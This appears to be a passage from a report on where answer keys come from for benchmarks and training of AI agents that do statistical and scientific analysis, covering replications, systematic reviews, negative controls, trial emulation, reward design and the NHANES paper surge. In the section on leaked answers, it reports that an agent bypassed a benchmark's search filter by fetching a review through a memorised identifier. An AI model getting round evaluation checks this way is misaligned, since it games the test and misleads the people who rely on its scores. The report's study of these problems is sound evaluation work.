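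Heat conduction is also a good candidate. Weston and colleagues' simulator reproduces known exact solutions to within 1%, and often much more closely. This agreement shows that the program solves its equations correctly, but not that a particular sample has no glued joint. Engineers also have established models of electrical power systems, and *TuneBench* (2026) uses published models to test whether agents can adjust them correctly.

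Genetics is a mixed case. The rules of inheritance are well understood, so builders can simulate people's genes fairly realistically. But in the LDL problem, they had to choose the size of the genetic effect, the response to statins and the reasons for attending.

Simulations of human behaviour are less reliable. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models played the customers of customer-service agents. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones.

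For most claims in VERITAS, there is no simulator that could supply the answer. To simulate the volume of the full left ventricle in HCM patients, for example, someone would first have to specify how much the disease changes that volume, which is what the hypothesis is about.

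## Can replications, trials or systematic reviews serve as the key?

To find out whether the full left ventricle holds less blood in HCM patients in general, someone has to measure patients outside the dataset. Replications, randomised trials and systematic reviews provide this evidence, and a benchmark builder can store their results as an answer key. Each result is an estimate from a limited number of people, so it is only a proxy for the truth about the population. But it can expose errors that rerunning the analysis on the original data would miss.

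Reproduction means repeating the original analysis on the original data, for example by running the same test on the same 60 scans. Replication means testing the same claim on new data, such as scans of another 60 people who meet the same criteria. A result generalises if it also holds in a different population, such as HCM patients with weak pumping, whom ACDC left out. Replication and generalisation are hard to separate, because a new study always differs from the old one in its people, place or time.

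### How often published results replicate

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The work was part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A replication succeeded if it gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. This happened for 55% of the claims and, with each paper counted once, 49% of the papers. Replications gave a significant result with the opposite pattern for another 10% of the papers, and no significant result for 40%.

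The median correlation also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of the papers, compared with the half or so expected if the original studies had not exaggerated their effects. If a builder had copied the label "supported" from these papers, new data would have failed to confirm it about half the time, and a copied effect size would usually have been too large.

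These rates apply to published positive results, so they are weak evidence about the VERITAS hypotheses, which the builders did not select for significance. They are more relevant to P-Bench's economics tasks, whose keys agree with published papers. The economics rate was 42.5%, but it comes from only 24 papers.

A failed replication does not prove the original claim false. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the size originally reported, but those sizes were often exaggerated. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people, the median size of the replications, would miss it about 35% of the time. A successful replication can also be misleading, because both studies may share a faulty measure or a confounder.

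The replication success rate also depends on how success is defined. SCORE applied 13 rules and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest rule required the original estimate to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. The most lenient rule pooled the original study and the replication, so the original's positive result counted towards success. A builder who turns replications into labels has to choose a rule, and none is generally accepted.

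### Agents as replicators

For *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) turned 39 of SCORE's replications into tasks for AI agents. Twenty of the claims met the human replicators' criteria for success, and 19 did not. The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that leads the project, explains in *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) that agents must therefore recognise when a result does not hold.

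The agent works in three stages:

1. **Extraction.** It reads the original paper, records details such as the method and result, and searches the web for new data that could test the claim.
2. **Generation.** It writes a plan for the replication, as the human teams did, and then runs the analysis on new data.
3. **Interpretation.** It compares the new result with the original and decides whether the criteria are met.

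Agents were worst at finding data. Of the 19 tasks that included a search, GPT-5 found at least one required source in 12 and all of them in three. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give the agent the correct data for the second stage, whatever it has found. In the main experiment, they also give it the human team's code, which it translates into Python if necessary.

GPT-5 reached the human team's verdict on 30 of the 39 claims (77%), o3 on 26, GPT-4o on 24 and GPT-5 mini on 19. Always answering "criteria met" would have matched 20 of the verdicts. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 62% to 87%. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts less often when it had to write its own code. All four models are now old.

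This key is still a dataset-level answer, because the agent analyses the replicators' data and the key is what the replicators concluded from those data. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a replication. That is useful, but it does not test whether an agent's conclusion from the original data would hold up in new data. Builders could test that with the same studies by giving the agent only the original data, asking for an estimate, and comparing it with the replication's result.

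### Systematic reviews as the reference

In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question, judge their quality and draw an overall conclusion. Reviews in the Cochrane database are among the most respected in medicine. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a benchmark, SciConBench, which had 9,214 questions by October 2026. Each question comes from a review's stated objective, and the key is the reviewers' conclusion.

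Agents search the web for their answers, so they could find the review itself. A filter removes pages from the Cochrane database, search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their heading, and search results published after the review. The main test uses 268 reviews published after the training cutoff of the eight systems in the original comparison.

A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent covers. If an agent states ten facts, and the review supports five and contradicts one, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers three of the reviewers' eight facts, its recall is 0.375. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is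 then 0.41.

GPT-6.1 Sol achieved that score, which is also the best with the filter on, but its training data may be recent enough to include some of the 268 reviews. The best of the original eight systems, o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 with the filter and 0.508 without it, so part of its unfiltered score evidently came from finding the answer. Jung and colleagues examined 20 records, and in 18 of them the agent drew faulty conclusions from its sources, for example by overstating the certainty of very uncertain evidence.

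Jung and colleagues define correctness by agreement with the review, so a true statement that the review does not support also lowers precision, and a low score doesn't mean that most of an agent's statements are false. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them, and Jung and colleagues accept that such disagreement can be legitimate. Reviews can also become outdated. Cochrane re-evaluates the literature every two years, though most conclusions remain stable, and 424 of the 9,531 reviews the team collected had been withdrawn.

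This key can record uncertainty about the population, which a "supported" or "refuted" label computed from one dataset cannot. But SciConBench grades how well an agent reads the literature. If an agent sees only 60 scans, a review could fairly be used to grade only a separate answer about what to believe. Cochrane reviews also mostly concern treatments, so few VERITAS hypotheses would have a matching review.

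### Drugs that should have no effect

Researchers in the Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) network test analysis methods on questions whose answers they are already confident of. They work with insurance claims and hospital records, where patients on different drugs may also differ in many other ways. Their negative controls are pairs of a drug and an outcome that they believe the drug does not cause. VERITAS uses the term more broadly, for any hypothesis that should fail.

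*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* gives the example of antidepressants and ingrown nails. Some antidepressants may be associated with ingrown nails because doctors prescribe those drugs mainly to older people, who get ingrown nails more often. A sound analysis should remove this association and find a hazard ratio close to 1.

OHDSI researchers studied the same outcome for the painkiller diclofenac in a large American insurance database. When they compared matched users of diclofenac and another painkiller, the hazard ratio was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.19. When they instead compared diclofenac use in people with and without ingrown nails, the odds ratio was 1.64, with an interval from 1.59 to 1.68. The second interval was narrow because the analysis had more than 400,000 cases, but it missed the true value.

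A single control could mislead by chance, so the researchers used hundreds. They also needed controls with a real effect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains that known drug effects are unsuitable because their size is often uncertain and may depend on the population. OHDSI researchers therefore make synthetic positive controls by adding an effect of known size to a negative control. Across the controls with enough data, the 95% intervals contained the true value 73% of the time in the matched comparison and 22% of the time in the other analysis.

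The controls can also correct later results, a procedure called empirical calibration. Analysts use the negative controls to estimate the method's average bias, μ, and how much the bias varies from one question to another, τ. Both are on the logarithmic scale. For a new estimate x with standard error s, the calibrated test statistic is:

z = (x − μ) / √(s² + τ²)

Suppose an agent reports a hazard ratio of 1.40, so the log hazard ratio x is 0.336, with a standard error of 0.10. The usual test gives z = 3.36 and a p-value of 0.0008. If the controls show an average bias of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the calibrated z is 0.236 / 0.180 = 1.31, and the p-value rises to 0.19. If the bias is the same for real effects, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio widens from 1.15–1.70 to 0.89–1.80.

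*Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* (Li, Schuemie and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to more than 11 million people with high blood pressure. It tested nine ways of making patients on different drugs comparable, using 12 drug comparisons, 160 negative control outcomes and four databases, which gave 69,120 estimates. It also added synthetic effects with hazard ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4. No method was best in every setting, and calibration greatly reduced the differences between most of the methods.

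Evaluators could use the same controls for AI agents. They would give an agent many drug–outcome pairs and count how often its 95% intervals contain the true value. This grades the agent against what drugs do to people, without penalising it for a single miss caused by sampling error. They would have to hide the drug and outcome names, because an agent can guess from the names alone that a painkiller does not cause ingrown nails.

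Negative controls have other limits. Researchers choose them partly because the literature contains no evidence of an effect, so a few may involve real effects that nobody has noticed. The controls also resemble side effects more than benefits. When a drug treats the outcome being studied, doctors prescribe it because of that outcome, so a method that gives correct results for a negative control such as ingrown nails may still fail.

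### Trials as a check on observational analyses

Randomised trials are usually the best evidence on whether a treatment works, because random assignment makes the groups comparable apart from chance differences. In a trial emulation, researchers design an analysis of existing records to imitate a particular trial and then compare its result with the trial's.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 trials with three American insurance databases. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the organisers chose trials that mattered to regulators and that claims data could plausibly imitate. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emulated and trial results, and 0.93 for the 16 trials that the project could imitate closely. In the paper's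 wider review of 106 pairs, the correlation was 0.58, and 0.83 for the 62 closer imitations.

Wang and colleagues also count how many pairs differ by no more than chance would explain. For two estimates a and b on the logarithmic scale, they calculate:

Z = (a − b) / √(SE_a² + SE_b²)

A pair agrees if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. Of the 106 pairs, 22 disagreed. About 5%, or five pairs, would disagree by chance if every pair measured the same effect without bias.

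Some of those emulations probably suffered from confounding, but others measured the effect in different people. In two emulations that used records of American veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial. Analysts may also be unable to see treatments given in hospital, or to follow patients long enough to detect a delayed effect. If a builder used the trial's result as the key, a faultless analysis of the veterans' records could count as wrong.

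An analyst who knows the trial's result can also steer the analysis towards it, even unintentionally, and a language model may have seen the result in training. Trials that are still running avoid this problem, because an agent could submit its analysis of existing records before the trial's results are released. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* reports that RCT-DUPLICATE selected ongoing trials as well as published ones. But trials can only answer questions about things that researchers can assign, so they can't test the effect of having HCM.

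### Grading on a second cohort

For a question like the one about HCM, a builder could use a second group of patients, or cohort, from another hospital. A possible protocol has five steps:

1. The builders state the estimand, such as the average difference in full left ventricular volume, relative to body size, between adults with HCM and healthy adults. They choose the hypotheses before seeing any results, because picking the significant ones would favour exaggerated effects.
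2. The agent receives cohort A and develops its analysis. It submits a program, an estimate and a 95% range for the result it expects in cohort B.
3. The evaluators freeze the program, so the agent cannot adjust it later.
4. They run it on cohort B, which the agent has never seen.
5. They also run a reference program on both cohorts.

HEP-Ex-Bench freezes the agent's program in the same way, but here the hidden data come from real patients.

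The evaluators should compare estimates instead of labels. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations in both places, and each cohort has 30 patients and 30 controls. Each analysis then has a 48% chance of a significant result. The two cohorts' labels, significant or not, would disagree in about 50% of cases (2 × 0.48 × 0.52), even though the analysis is sound and the truth is the same.

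Wang and colleagues' Z allows for sampling error in both cohorts, but small cohorts make it a weak test:

| People per group in cohort A | People per group in cohort B | Largest gap between estimates that still counts as agreement (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 30 | 300 | 0.53 | 45% |
| 300 | 300 | 0.23 | 99% |

With 30 people per group in both cohorts, estimates of 0.5 in one and −0.2 in the other would count as agreement. A much larger second cohort would only partly help, because the error in the first cohort's estimate would remain.

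Agreement between two large cohorts is good evidence that the result does not depend on one hospital's patients. It does not rule out an error that both hospitals share, such as one from the way experts outline the papillary muscles.

The reference program helps explain a disagreement between cohorts. If only the agent's estimate changes, its analysis probably relies on some peculiarity of cohort A. For example, it may use an exclusion rule that suits one scanner. If both programs' estimates change by a similar amount, the likely causes are chance or a real difference in patients or measurements, and little of the disagreement is due to the agent's analysis. The agent may still have been overconfident if the result in cohort B falls outside the range it predicted. Over many hypotheses, evaluators could check whether about 95% of an agent's ranges contain the new result.

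### Cost, delay and leaked answers

Evidence from outside the dataset is slow and expensive to collect. The New York Times (2026) reports that SCORE began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers. Its main results appeared in April 2026. Of 1,500 papers eligible for replication, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. The selection depended largely on feasibility, so studies that are expensive to repeat may be under-represented. Nguyen and colleagues then found only 39 replications with a clear test and all the materials they needed, fewer than the 64 hypotheses in VERITAS.

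Published answers also leak to the agents being tested. SCORE's replication data are openly available, so newer models may have learned the verdicts in training. On SciConBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past the filter by retrieving a review's text from another database, using an identification number it had memorised. Jung and colleagues closed that route but expect agents to find others. A private second cohort is safer, but developers who repeatedly adjust their agents to improve a score on it will gradually fit them to those patients.

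A sensible compromise is to compute keys for all hypotheses and collect outside evidence for the few whose labels are most in doubt. In VERITAS, the HCM hypothesis would be a good place to start. Scanning 100 new patients and 100 new controls would give about 94% power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations.

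## What happens when agents are trained or trusted on dataset-level answers?

Replications and trials cannot supply the thousands of answers that training takes, so Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1 on simulated tasks with computed keys.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first attempted 4,611 of the simulated tasks, and a smaller model learned to imitate the 3,851 attempts that passed a quality check, which required the same decision as the answer key. The smaller model then went through reinforcement learning. It attempted each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

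### How a p-value becomes a reward

The score of an attempt is:

reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z(p̂) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × c

Here p̂ is the agent's p-value and p* is the key's. The function z converts each to a z-score, as in P-Bench's strict rule, but caps it at 5, so all p-values below about 6 in ten million count as equal. The last term, c, is 1 if the agent's decision matches the key's and 0 otherwise. An attempt without reasoning, code or a readable answer scores zero.

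Suppose the answer key is p = 0.04 and the agent reports 0.06. The z-scores are 2.05 and 1.88, so the p-value part of the score is exp(−0.17), or about 0.84. The agent gets the decision wrong, because only 0.04 is significant, but it scores 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.76. An agent that reported 0.0001 would get the decision right and score only 0.24. This is sensible because 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same evidence, while 0.0001 suggests a different analysis.

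An agent also earns more for choosing a suitable test, even though the reward doesn't specify which test to use. In one simulated task, 200 web requests go to two groups of servers, and the question is whether the groups differ in speed. The times are heavily skewed. The Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.018, the value in the answer key, and an ordinary t-test gives 0.071. An agent that ran the t-test would earn a reward of about 0.52 instead of 1.

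### "Reject" keys for effects that do not exist

Each simulation has a null, borderline or medium effect size. The answer key is still the result of the standard test on the simulated sample and, as Miao and colleagues write, "not the true generative parameter".

In a null task, the simulated population has no effect, but a valid test at the 5% level still gives a significant result in about one sample in 20. In those samples the answer key is "reject", so an agent that reports no significant effect loses reward even though it is right about the population. If a third of the 8,642 tasks are null, about 140 of them have such a key.

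Disagreements in the other direction, where the key is "do not reject" although the effect exists, are probably more common. The borderline tasks contain a real effect, tuned so that the p-value lands near the threshold. If half of the p-values land above it, well over a thousand keys disagree with the truth in this way. These keys are less misleading, because failing to reject a null hypothesis is not the same as concluding that it is true.

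The defence of training on dataset-level answers is that it teaches a correct procedure, and a 5% error rate is part of that procedure. A key based on the simulated truth would penalize some sound analyses and could also teach a bad habit. If two thirds of the simulations contain an effect, an agent would best match the truth by reporting an effect even at p = 0.10, which would work on this simulator but not in real research.

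Dataset-level answers are the better target for training an agent to run a test, but they don't teach it how much to believe the result. That depends on how many of the hypotheses people give it are true. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. If half are true, it finds 400 real effects and 25 false ones, so 6% of its discoveries are false. If only one in ten is true, it finds 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% are false. The agent runs the tests correctly in both cases and would earn the same reward.

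Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate only single hypotheses and do not correct for multiple tests or consider whether an effect is large enough to matter. They warn that statistical agents could "lend false legitimacy to weak claims".

### What the training achieved

| Model | Easy tasks, strict rule | Hard tasks, right decision | Hard tasks, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B (before training) | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
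| Fisher-R1-7B | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B (before training) | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

These gains are large, and they carried over from simulated data to P-Bench's real data. But much of the improvement came from avoiding operational failures, which is a more basic skill than statistical judgement. In one run through all 425 tasks, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had 185 operational failures and the trained one had 36. Wrong choices of method fell from 50 to 29. Even the larger Fisher-R1 fails the strict rule on two thirds of its attempts at hard tasks.

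### Training tasks from research code

Other developers take their answer keys from scientists' published programs. For *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) built 565 tasks, at about $3 each, from 239 collections of research code. They ran a scientist's program, kept its output as the reference, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a script to check whether an agent's output is acceptable. They dropped tasks that relied on invented data, and used a language model to check that the reference output was complete and meaningful.

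The generated scripts were tested against human-written ones on 424 solutions to 50 tasks. The two agreed 87.5% of the time, but a script that rejected everything would have agreed 86.1% of the time, because the human-written scripts rejected most of the solutions. The reported rates imply that the generated scripts accepted 72 solutions, 33 of which the human-written scripts rejected.

The training data contained only attempts that the generated scripts accepted, so it probably included many wrong ones, although the share of wrong attempts may differ for the models that produced this data. Training on it still raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on ScienceAgentBench from 14.7% to 18.9%.

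*POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took this approach much further, with 97,659 tasks from 7,110 code collections. An agent may have to reproduce a whole analysis, carry out one part of it, fill in a missing step or repair a planted error. Qwen3.5-27B's average score across six benchmarks rose from 44.3% to 51.5% after it was trained on successful solutions to these tasks.

GPT-5.5 checks each task for what Zhang and colleagues call scientific validity, meaning that the calculation makes scientific sense, the program does what the instructions describe, and any planted error is really there. Human reviewers then judged whether the logic of 600 tasks was valid "under the assumptions given in the task" and passed 573 (95.5%).

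One task shows how much those assumptions can cover. The agent has to predict which proteins of a mouse coronavirus could infect humans by comparing short fragments of each protein with a database and applying a prescribed formula. The answer key is the formula's prediction, so if the formula is wrong about the virus, an agent has to reproduce the wrong prediction to pass. This is fine for teaching agents to carry out an analysis, but calling the check "scientific validity" overstates what it tests.

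### Hundreds of papers from one survey

Outside training there is no answer key, so the agent's user has only a p-value and a conclusion that may look ready to publish. The American health survey NHANES shows how easily such results can arise by chance. It interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the data. The latest cycle has over 700 variables. Testing every pair of 700 would take about 245,000 tests, and about 12,000 would be significant at the 5% level even if no variables were related.

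In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that link a single predictor to a health condition in these data. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Byrne and Stender (2025) point out in *More science friction for less science fiction* that all of them had passed peer review.

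Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant link. None corrected for the tests in the other papers, so Suchak and colleagues did it for them, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method. This method limits the expected share of false discoveries. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which:

p ≤ (k / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

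All results up to that rank stay significant. Only 13 of the 28 did. The link between muscle mass and depression was no longer significant despite its p-value of 0.008, because the limit at its rank was 0.007.

The other 15 links may still be true. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which leaves out the sum in the denominator, would have kept all 28 because every p-value was already below 0.05. But both calculations assume that researchers tested only the 28 links they published. For 28 tests the sum is 3.93, so the stricter correction is equivalent to the common one for 110 tests. In a survey with 700 variables, 110 attempts to find a link with depression seems a modest guess.

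Suchak and colleagues also found that researchers often used only part of the survey. Of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. Two papers tested the marker's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. There may be good reasons for such choices, but trying several periods and keeping only the one that gave a significant result would produce the same pattern.

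### How much of this is due to AI?

Nobody knows what part AI played in the surge of NHANES papers. The surge coincides with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI helped with both analysis and writing. But they did not establish how any particular paper was produced, and ready-made software for downloading and analysing NHANES data could also speed up the work without a language model.

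The authors' locations also suggest other causes. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a primary author at an institution in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 onwards. AI tools spread through many countries at once, so publishing incentives or paper mills, which sell manuscripts to paying clients, probably matter as well.

The pattern extends beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health datasets and flagged nine, which together had 11,577 more publications in 2025 than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can hardly tell paper mills from individuals using language models, and that some of the growth may have legitimate causes.

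The evidence that AI could do this is better. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, used language models to turn published NHANES papers into three "new" manuscripts, in about two hours each. All three stayed within the usual limits of a leading plagiarism checker. Maupin and colleagues also found 411 real papers that repeated another paper's analysis of the same link, but they cannot tell from their counts how those papers were produced.

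### Does a significant result need an experiment?

Fa and Culjak used the same survey to show how easily agents can produce opposite findings. They gave two agents the 2017–2018 data. One had to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded, even though they were allowed to use only defensible methods.

| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
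|---|---|---|---|
| find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The conclusions conflict much more than the estimates do. The first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval, and both estimates are tiny on a scale from 0 to 27. Yet under a p-value key, the two analyses would be near opposites. If the first agent's result were the key, Fisher-R1's reward for the second would be below 0.04. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, but Bertran's team found similar effects of instructions across thousands of runs.

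Fa and Culjak believe that only experiments can settle such a dispute. A causal conclusion depends on assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers cannot test those assumptions with the same correlations. But they also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's view that no isolated experiment is enough.

For now, they propose that every observational claim made with an agent's help come with the best available attempt to refute it. Reviewers would also run their own agents to try to refute the claim. This used to take too much expert time, but an agent can now attack an analysis with as little effort as it takes to produce one.

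The strongest reply is that existing data can also refute claims, without an experiment. Maupin and colleagues cite an NHANES study in which the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for food security and diet quality. Three other papers that reported the link from simpler analyses had 30 citations in total, while the more careful study had two. The evidence against the claim was available, but most researchers overlooked it.

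Repeated testing need not produce more false discoveries either. Fa and Culjak themselves discuss POPPER, a system of agents that runs a series of tests, each of which could count against a hypothesis. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, and multiplies the e-values together. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, provided each new test is valid given the earlier results. Three tests with e-values of 3, 2 and 4 have a product of 24, which is enough to reject "no effect" at the 5% level.

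Fa and Culjak rightly answer that POPPER only reanalyses existing databases and can still mistake an association for a mechanism. Its error control accounts for chance but not for confounding. For example, people who don't get enough good food may have both less vitamin D and more depression in every sample, even if low vitamin D doesn't cause depression.

The same limit applies to testing a claim on a second cohort, which is easy with NHANES because it recruits new participants for each cycle. Testing on a later cycle would rule out many chance findings but would not reveal a confounder present in both cycles. A trial that assigned vitamin D at random would balance that confounder between groups.

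How much evidence to demand therefore depends on the claim. "Vitamin D prevents depression" is a causal claim, so it needs an experiment. "The full left ventricle holds less blood in HCM patients" only describes a difference between groups, so it needs good measurements of more patients from more hospitals.

Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider papers based only on NHANES unless they include further research, such as data from the researchers' own institutions. PLOS One now rejects 94% of such papers, up from 40%. Ide and Nakayama worry that these restrictions will also keep out honest exploratory work. Requiring a documented attempt to refute the finding, or a test on a later survey cycle, would target weak claims instead of restricting everyone who uses the survey.
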